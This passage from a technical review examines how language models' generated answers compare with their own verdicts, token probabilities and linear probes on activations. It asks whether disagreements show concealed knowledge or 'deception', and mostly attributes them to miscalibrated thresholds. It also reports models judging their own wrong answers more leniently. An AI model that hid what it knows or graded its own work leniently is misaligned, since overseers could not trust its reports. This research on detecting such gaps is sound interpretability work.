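At the other extreme, Llama-2-7B's score on trivia fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose among its own answers. Choosing at random would have left the score about the same. The model either favoured its worse answers or often failed to pick one, since the scoring rule gives an unusable reply the score of the worst candidate.

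Two Flan models, which learned by filling in missing stretches of text, did gain from choosing. Flan-T5 XXL rose from 28.7% to 34.5% on trivia. This might mean that ordinary next-token pretraining favours generation over judgement, but the Flan models also learned from different data.

Later training affects judgement too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, rewarding either correct solutions or correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. They then had each model judge solutions by another model. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learning to solve problems raised judging accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while learning to judge raised it to 62.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much either way, from 64.5% to 68.8% or 69.5%. Models trained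 only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve them.

### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines what a correct explanation shows about understanding. It describes an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and calls the correct one f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that separates f* from every mistaken interpretation a person might hold. Defining a haiku can serve as a keystone because people misunderstand haikus in only a few predictable ways, and someone who defines the form correctly can usually recognise one. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from f*.

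"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example to a specification and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper reports a rate of 0.55 for classifying examples, but it doubles the error rate for this task so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore classified about 27.5% of examples incorrectly. This is a lower error rate than for writing examples, although the tasks were not equally difficult. The paper argues that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but it supports this with examples rather than measured human scores.

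In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme, so it could judge the rhyme correctly but didn't apply that judgement when writing.

The paper also tests whether models agree with their own work. In one test, a model writes an example or a non-example of a concept and later classifies it. The mismatch score, again doubled, was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering. In another test, a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades its answers. A disagreement means that the answer or the grade was wrong, so disagreements give a lower bound on errors. On this test, o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so neither score looks like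 a general measure of whether a model understands its own output.

### What decides the sign of the gap

Whether a model judges better than it generates depends partly on how hard the answer is to check. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps between the two abilities from computational gaps, where checking a solution can take far less work than finding it, and from aesthetic gaps, such as recognising good prose that one couldn't write. In their experiments with invented facts, models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and their ability to verify facts lasted better than their ability to state them when training moved on to other facts. Recognising a name given in the question is easier than producing it unaided.

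But a model that can carry out a calculation may still fail to check whether the starting assumptions are consistent. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable engineering problems with versions altered to make them impossible. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 solvable problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7.

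How close the wrong options are to the right answer can also change the result. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, accuracy at choosing rose well above accuracy at generating. With harder options, GPT-4's accuracy at choosing fell from 100% to 19% on XSUM.

A model may also judge its own errors more leniently. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. At these ratios, a judge that would otherwise accept 40% of wrong answers would accept between 61% and 85% of its own. Testing a model on wrong answers it didn't write can therefore overstate how well it catches its own.

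Finally, the scoring rule can change whether a model appears better at generating or verifying, even when its answers stay the same. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right final score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its average verification accuracy was 84%, or 34 points above generation. But always answering "yes" would score 50%. One of the researchers' measures subtracts this 50%, leaving 34%, which is 16 points below generation. Rescaling the result so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100% gives 68%, or 18 points above generation. Generation needs no similar correction because a guess at the exact score would almost never be right.

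### What a gap can show about knowledge

When a model judges better than it generates, it has some information that its answers don't reflect. That information may be enough to recognise an answer but not to produce it, as with GPT 5.4 and old basketball scores. The clearest case is Davidson's invented facts, which the models could verify before they had learned to state them, so at that stage the models had no complete answer to conceal. There is stronger evidence that a model has knowledge it isn't using when it already produces the right answer in some of its samples and reliably picks it out.

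When a model generates better than it judges, the natural explanation is that it lacks understanding. It may have learned what good answers look like without learning to tell why one is right, or it may never have learned to apply that knowledge when judging. To claim that the model is concealing its understanding, we would need evidence that it judges the matter correctly somewhere, despite its poor verdicts. Neither a low judging score nor fluent writing provides that evidence.

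Counting failures on the impossible engineering problems isn't enough to distinguish what a model knows from what it outputs. Opus 4.8 failed to reject 23 of the problems. In 8 of those replies it stated the contradiction, and in 5 of the 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible situation, so readers could see that it had noticed the problem and answered anyway. The newer Claude models Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also stated the contradiction, but nearly always answered a repaired version of the problem, which is a reasonable way to help an engineer even if it doesn't count as a rejection. Opus 4.8's other 15 failed replies don't mention the contradiction, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the model missed it or detected it and left it out.

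## Comparing the emitted answer with the probabilities behind it

When a reply leaves out a problem that the model should have noticed, researchers often can't tell from the text alone whether the model detected it. The probabilities behind the text contain more information. Even if the model always outputs YES, researchers who can access these probabilities can check whether the YES-minus-NO margin differs between true and false statements. This check needs no probe, so it makes sense to try it before looking for knowledge in the activations.

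### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of this measurement. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True), rather than its verdict.

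If the model puts all its probability on the two options, P(True) equals 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin between them. In the New Zealand example, P(True) is 0.40 for Wellington, 0.08 for Auckland and 0.04 for Christchurch. Because P(True) increases with m, both rank answers in the same order and have the same AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues tested mostly base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. However, P(True) was typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the AUROC. When P(True) is well calibrated, answers rated 70% are right about 70% of the time. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own.

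In a model that had gone through preference training, the probabilities were far too extreme. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, a logit margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, but dividing it by 2.5 gives a margin of 2 and a probability of 88.1%. The division never changes a margin's sign, so it can't correct a misplaced decision threshold, and a model that answers YES to everything will still do so.

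Later results with P(True) vary widely. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.812, so Gemini's output contained information about which answers were right that P(True) did not capture. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well but barely changed when a user asked again or agreed with the model.

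A method can also reduce overconfidence without improving ranking or calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), P(True) cut a measure of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7, but reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy only from 0.357 to 0.340. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in tuned models, confidence stated in words is better calibrated than confidence computed from logits. A poor result from one output-based measure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about whether its answer is correct.

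### Direct probabilities and prompted answers

P(True) still depends on asking the model a question about its answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared responses to such questions with the probabilities the model gives the text itself. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In the prompted version, the model sees the same words and a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities in both versions.

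The study covered six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge whether a sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One exception was a small test in Mandarin Chinese, where GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence 60% of the time by direct probability and 80% when prompted. Direct measurement and prompting agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from predicting the next word.

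The scoring may explain part of the direct method's advantage on grammar. The direct method compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", so it needed no threshold. The yes/no prompt presented each sentence separately, and the model had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the grammatical sentence and a lower one for the ungrammatical sentence. A model that leans towards "Yes" would fail, even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence than for the other. Prompted accuracy rose when the prompt included both sentences, as expected if the threshold was misplaced, although the comparison may also have made the task easier.

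Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant grammatical knowledge. But the direct method requires access to the model's probabilities, and companies can withdraw that access. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

Prompting has since become more accurate but no better at reporting the model's own probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models and found high accuracy with both prompts and probabilities, but no evidence that a model's prompted answers tracked its own probabilities more closely than they tracked those of a very similar model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that prompts may test something like comprehension,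 while probabilities test production. If so, the two can disagree because they test different abilities, even when the model is withholding nothing.

### How a perfect ranking can score 50%

Suppose a model judges four conclusions, two valid and two invalid. Its YES-minus-NO margins are 5 and 4 for the valid ones and 3 and 2 for the invalid ones. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES to all four and its accuracy is 50%. But each valid conclusion has a higher margin than either invalid one, so the AUROC is 1. If we move the threshold from 0 to 3.5, all four answers become correct.

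The average margin is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the average lies about 3.1 standard deviations above zero. This distance is the threshold offset. A large offset means the model gives nearly the same answer to every case, however well its margins rank them.

Accuracy alone can't detect a misplaced threshold between yes and no. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether older models, including BERT and GPT-2, could tell if a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The models' yes/no answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, while probes reached 58% to 65%. The paper concludes that the models' knowledge doesn't reach the output, but it doesn't report how well the output probabilities ranked the sentence pairs, so a misplaced threshold could explain some or all of the difference.

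In the same paper's name-recognition test, the prompt offered four labels, such as person and location, but none for ordinary words, whereas the probe had five classes. When prompted, BERT found 100% of the names, but only 7% of the words it labeled as names were names. It could hardly have done much better, because it had no way to reject an ordinary word.

### Twelve hundred answers of YES

The small model that approved all 1,200 conclusions is a real case of this. Villuri and colleagues built its test from 30 patterns of logical argument, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out for 20 different topics. For each of the 600 arguments, they gave the model the premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, once with the true conclusion and once with a false version, called a foil.

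Each foil differs from the true conclusion by a single change in meaning. In 527 of the 600 foils, the change reverses a claim, for example by negating it. The other foils replace one named thing with another or swap two parts of the sentence. One foil swaps "application" and "module", so it contains exactly the same words as the true conclusion.

The model, Qwen3-0.6B, also answered YES to 503 more foils made with fixed rules, and it still answered YES when the answer options were in reverse order.

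Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 argument patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every pattern so that the probe could not rely on familiar ones. Its AUROC on the held-out patterns was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on each. Since the margin reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, most of the information available to the probe was also present in the output logits. But the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so none of this information changed the answer.

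A model might also rank conclusions by how plausible they sound, without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises and training a new probe. Its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. On foils that swapped the roles of two things, AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model did compute something from the premises. On negated conclusions, though, the probe reached 0.933 without the premises. Since most foils reverse a claim, much of the 0.964 probably reflects the wording of the conclusion, and the same may be true of the margin's 0.887.

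### Repairing the answers with one number

The researchers next chose a single threshold for the margin, again using 29 patterns and testing on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The threshold was about 2.93, so under the repaired rule an answer counts as NO unless YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO.

The repair doesn't need labeled answers. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which assumes only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. But in ordinary use, nobody knows what share of a model's YES answers should be NO. A standard correction, which estimates the model's lean from meaningless placeholder text, reached only 55.9%. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question was also less accurate on others, falling as low as 63% where the offsets were very different.

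Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. They reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly stopped the model from favouring YES and did little to help it tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins achieved accuracy that high, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

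### Larger models and other answer words

The threshold problem had disappeared in the larger models from the same family:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
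| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy on the rest was 93.7%. Someone who compared only the free replies with the probe would have found a large gap and might have mistaken the model's failure to follow the answer format for hidden knowledge.

The probe kept a small lead over the margin. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these (63.4%). But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, a net gain of only about 22 trials. It must therefore have made about 30 errors on trials that the model got right, so the probe isn't always the one to trust when the two disagree.

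Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompt's phrasing, answer words and option order for five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less than accuracy did. Changing the prompt affected accuracy mostly by moving the threshold.

Another 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it doesn't. With one order of options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. In the four-item example, the valid conclusions would have margins of 2 and 3 and the invalid ones 4 and 5. No threshold would get more than half of them right. Swapping the two answers at a threshold of 3.5 would get all four right, because the model has separated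 the conclusions correctly but attached the wrong symbols to them.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations for answers that carry no information about the truth:

| | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What can repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | a method that reads the activations |
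| Absence | low | about as low | nothing in the measured activations |

"Concealment" here means only that the verdict can be recovered with a probe but not from the margin. It doesn't imply that the model is trying to hide anything. The reversed symbols fit none of the three descriptions, because the margin is highly informative but favors the wrong answer. A finding of absence also depends on the method, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly.

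To check that the method doesn't always find a verdict, the researchers built a maze task whose wording gives no clues to the answer. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges whether a statement of its final position is true. Each false position is the true endpoint of a different path with the same number of moves, so a probe that sees only the stated position scores exactly 0.500.

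Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to chance, so there was little sign of a verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. There was some verdict to find on these shorter paths, but the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. The probe contributed relatively more in this task, where the wording gave no clue to the answer, which complicates the conclusion from the logic task that the gap is mostly a matter of the threshold.

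The evidence also comes from synthetic tasks in English and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The probe's lead over the margin shrank on the logic task as the models got larger, but that doesn't establish what happens in much larger models or on questions with less clear-cut answers.

A threshold offset explains how the verdict fails to affect the answer, but not why the threshold is where it is. A model deliberately trained to approve every conclusion could produce the same pattern of positive margins in the right order. A constant YES is evidence against the idea that the model selects particular conclusions to misrepresent, but ruling out a trained tendency to approve would require evidence about the training.

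### Visible clues in written answers

A one-word answer contains only the verdict. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, the text often showed whether the conclusion was correct. The models tended to fail by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions, so the length and format of the text were useful clues.

The study compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer. When answers were marked correct by keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new material and the probes had 0.856. When judgements by two other language models replaced keyword matching, the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Under this stricter standard, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the probe's information to the visible features didn't help.

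Keyword matching can by itself produce a misleading result because it partly rewards the form of an answer. The activations contain information about that form, so a probe can predict the labels without detecting whether the conclusion is right. Even before the model began its answer, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness better than the probes did.

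The activations may still contain knowledge beyond the text. The next kind of experiment tries to measure this hidden knowledge, but to show that it exists, researchers need to compare what they find in the activations with everything an observer could learn without reading them.

### Answers recovered from partial reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and may have the answer well before they state it. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut this reasoning short and tried two ways of getting an answer. In one, they let the model continue freely from the cut eight times. In the other, they added a phrase introducing the final answer, so that the model had to give it immediately.

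The main test ran Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on 500 maths problems and cut the reasoning off after the first 10%. At least six of the eight free continuations reached the right answer on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was right on only 34%. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already knows many answers that it can't yet state.

Their other results suggest that the model still had much of the computation left to do at the cut. In a sample of 100 problems, the free continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original reasoning. If the model does all the remaining work before it answers, a correct answer doesn't show that it had the answer at the cut.

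The first 10% of the reasoning also made little difference. Among problems the model could solve, continuations from that point were right 89.0% of the time, while a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right on 87.6% of them. By the same standard, the model would "know" most of the answers before it wrote any reasoning.

About 30% of the wrong forced answers were intermediate results. For example, one problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). All eight free continuations gave the correct answer, 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after applying f twice.

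In a test with 50 problems, the accuracy of forced answers also rose as the reasoning went on, from 32% after 2% of the reasoning to 91% after half of it, while free continuations stayed near 90% throughout. We would expect this if the model worked out most of the answers during the first half.

Accuracy on 100 problems ranged from 5% to 41% across five wordings of the forced request, compared with 80% for free continuation. Some of the gap may therefore come from an unnatural interruption, as Wang and Zhu argue, but even the best wording left a gap of 39 percentage points.

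They support this explanation with a mathematical bound. The gap in the probability of a right answer can't exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of outcomes. But the bound holds for any two ways of producing an answer, including a quick guess and a full calculation, so it can't show whether the answer was already present.

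When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the early reasoning with random ones, the success rate of free continuations fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They take this as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the model could also have worked out the answer again from the question.

A smaller result gives better evidence that a final answer can omit something the model had already found. Qwen3-8B got 29 problems wrong after its full reasoning but right when Wang and Zhu stopped it early. In the full reasoning for these problems, they found that the model had reached the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Because the correct answer appears in the model's own text, it doesn't have to be inferred from what the model might have written next. But the model's later reasoning may have led it to reject the correct answer, in which case the final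 answer is a mistake rather than a lie.

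## Comparing probes on internal activations with outputs

A probe uses a model's activations to score answers, so it may identify right answers that the output doesn't favor. But researchers train probes on labeled answers and usually take the model's output without tuning it on those labels. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the output because of its training, even if the model knows nothing beyond what its output expresses.

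### Training and testing a correctness probe

Most correctness probes are logistic regressions. Such a probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights and constant so that answers labeled correct get high probabilities and answers labeled incorrect get low ones.

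Gekhman and colleagues run each question and answer through the model as if the model had just written the answer, and record the activations. They fit one probe per layer, choose the best layer using about 200 questions, and test that probe on about 1,700 others. They remove any training question that also appears in the test. For questions about marriages, they also make sure no person in a training question is the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

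What a probe learns depends on the wrong answers in its training data. Models rarely produce the wrong answers that researchers make up, so a probe trained on those might only learn to detect improbable text. Researchers can instead label the model's own answers to many questions. Most right answers then come from questions the model usually gets right, and most wrong ones from questions it usually gets wrong, so the probe might learn to detect familiar questions.

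Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, then sampled at a high temperature until it gave a wrong answer. This produced 4,000 labeled answers to 2,000 questions, and training on half as many worked almost as well. They didn't test whether the other ways of choosing answers would have changed their results.

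### Early claims

In *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates true from false without using correctness labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labeled examples in *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023). Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of a model's 30 answers in *LLMs know more than they show* (2024). Probes in this period were usually slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers likened the difference to deception.

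Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that the truth probes they tested failed after simple changes to the statements, such as adding a negation. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. One that labels both the same way has probably learned something that correlated with truth in its training examples, such as how often the words occur together.

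### Knowledge as a share of pairs

Gekhman and colleagues wanted a definition of knowledge that would apply equally to probes and outputs. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and form every possible pair of a correct answer and a wrong one. For a given scoring method,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments use only one. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the method orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

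Suppose a model has to name the author of *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so both names are correct. Pairing each correct name with each of three wrong answers gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | yes | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Mary Ann Evans | yes | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Jane Austen | no | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
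| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Thomas Hardy | no | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Generation probability ranks George Eliot above only Brontë and Hardy, and Mary Ann Evans above none of the wrong answers. P(True) ranks both correct names above Brontë and Hardy but below Austen. The probe ranks both above all three. K is therefore 0.33 for generation probability, 0.67 for P(True) and 1 for the probe.

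By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge when the average K of an internal score exceeds that of the best external score by a statistically reliable margin. An internal score can use the model's activations, while an external score can use only its token probabilities. In the example, the probe's K is 0.33 higher than that of P(True), a relative gap of 50%. Comparing the probe only with the generation probabilities would give a relative gap of 200%, mostly because the model has difficulty producing a name it can recognise.

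A misplaced threshold can't create a gap in K, which depends only on the order of the scores. This holds even if the threshold is off by different amounts on different questions, because K only compares answers to the same question. Those differences can affect an AUROC calculated over a whole dataset, which also compares a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. K would still be distorted if the model favored some answers to a question for reasons unrelated to truth, such as their length or familiarity.

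### Results from three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a work. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. For 64% of questions, the correct answer wasn't among these, so they added it from their dataset.

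Another language model labeled the answers. People checked 1,080 of its labels and found that over 99% were accurate, but that figure is easy to reach because wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1. On questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it marked as correct were wrong. One such mistake can change K* from 1 to 0, but it affects K less.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral if the average weights the models equally. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is a relative gap of 40%.

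P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it did well enough on Llama to explain that model's small gap. The probe's lead over the generation probabilities was much larger. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore reveal much of the knowledge that seems hidden when it writes one.

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three: the generation probability, the same probability adjusted for answer length, and P(True) with one prompt. A better checking prompt might close some of the gap. Unlike the external scores, the probe also learned from 4,000 labeled answers.

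### Correct answers that the models never produced

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one on 9% of all questions, or about a sixth of those the model always got wrong. Also requiring the correct answer to have a generation probability below 0.01 lowered the figure to 7.2%.

Chance explains little of this when there are many candidate answers. On the marriage questions, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ordering would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time. Chance matters more when there are few candidates, as with the Volvo bus question, which had only six.

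Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model can't readily produce the name, but its activations distinguish the name from the alternatives once someone supplies it. This is very different from a model that could readily produce the name but selects another.

Using the probe to choose among the samples raised average accuracy slightly, to 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for choosing the answer with the highest generation probability. The comparison omits P(True), the strongest external score. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. K counts every correctly ordered pair, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. If the correct answer were always added to the candidates, the probe would reach 32.0% on average, but adding it requires already knowing it.

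### Disagreements at different levels of confidence

K does not account for how confident each score is, which affects whether a disagreement looks like deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, the question is whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The model's output favours "yes", while a probe on its activations favours "no".

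They distinguish three patterns:

- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word for consistency with earlier papers and don't claim that the model intends anything.
- Heterogeneity: the model's answers are better on some questions, and the probe is better on others.

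The tests used general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims about people and things (CREAK). The combined score in the table is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with the weight chosen on separate questions. A dash means combining them didn't beat the probe.

| Accuracy (%) | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
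|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the models' answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to this difference in calibration. Suppose there are 100 questions on which a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and a well-calibrated probe gives "no" a probability of 55%. The probe will be right on about 55 questions and the model on about 45. One could list 55 cases in which the model's output was "yes" and its activations pointed to the correct answer, "no". But the probe's probability for "no" was only 55% in each case, and using its answers instead of the model's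 would yield only about ten more correct answers across the 100 questions.

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident disagreements between the probe and the model's output were rare, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Combining the two improved results on SciQ, which also suggests that each contained information the other lacked. If the probe simply revealed what the model knew, the model's answer would add little.

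Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases in which the probe was wrong. The models' accuracy on CREAK was close to 50%, which a misplaced threshold can produce. A model that leans heavily towards "true" will be confidently wrong about every false claim, and each false claim that the probe confidently rejects will count as "deception". Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset, and they expect better prompts to change the results, especially on CREAK.

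### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

The advantage of probes also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Its main dataset was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

A simpler classifier did about as well. It compresses the activations to a few dimensions, usually between two and eight, then finds the average position of the correct answers and of the incorrect ones. A new answer scores higher the nearer it lies to the "correct" average relative to the other. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared this score with P(True) on four datasets:

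| AUROC | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER (fact checking) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distance to the two averages | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| Difference | +0.452 | +0.015 | +0.032 | −0.011 |

On ordinary questions, asking the model worked about as well as reading its activations. The size of the TruthfulQA gap in the table is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.64 for P(True) on the same model and dataset. With the probe at 0.94, the gap would be about 0.30.

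These AUROCs compare answers across questions, so P(True) may have a lower AUROC partly because it is high for both answers to one question and low for both answers to another. Calculating K within each question would show how much this lowers it. However, a single misplaced threshold can't explain the difference.

Cho and colleagues' explanation is that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output probabilities reflect what it believes rather than whether the belief is correct. If so, a wrong answer on TruthfulQA isn't a lie. The activations might distinguish popular myths from accurate statements even if the model doesn't believe the accurate ones.

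The classifier may also have learned something particular to TruthfulQA. Probes trained only on that dataset had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, mostly well below chance, which means they tended to rank the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. New probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 to 0.99, so the activations did separate its correct answers from its fabricated ones, but along a different direction.

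Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five tuned models in this test. The GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, but they were smaller and untuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning. These averages exclude TruthfulQA as a target, so the largest gap between probe and output comes from a classifier trained on other labeled TruthfulQA questions.

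### Using the training data as a third reference point

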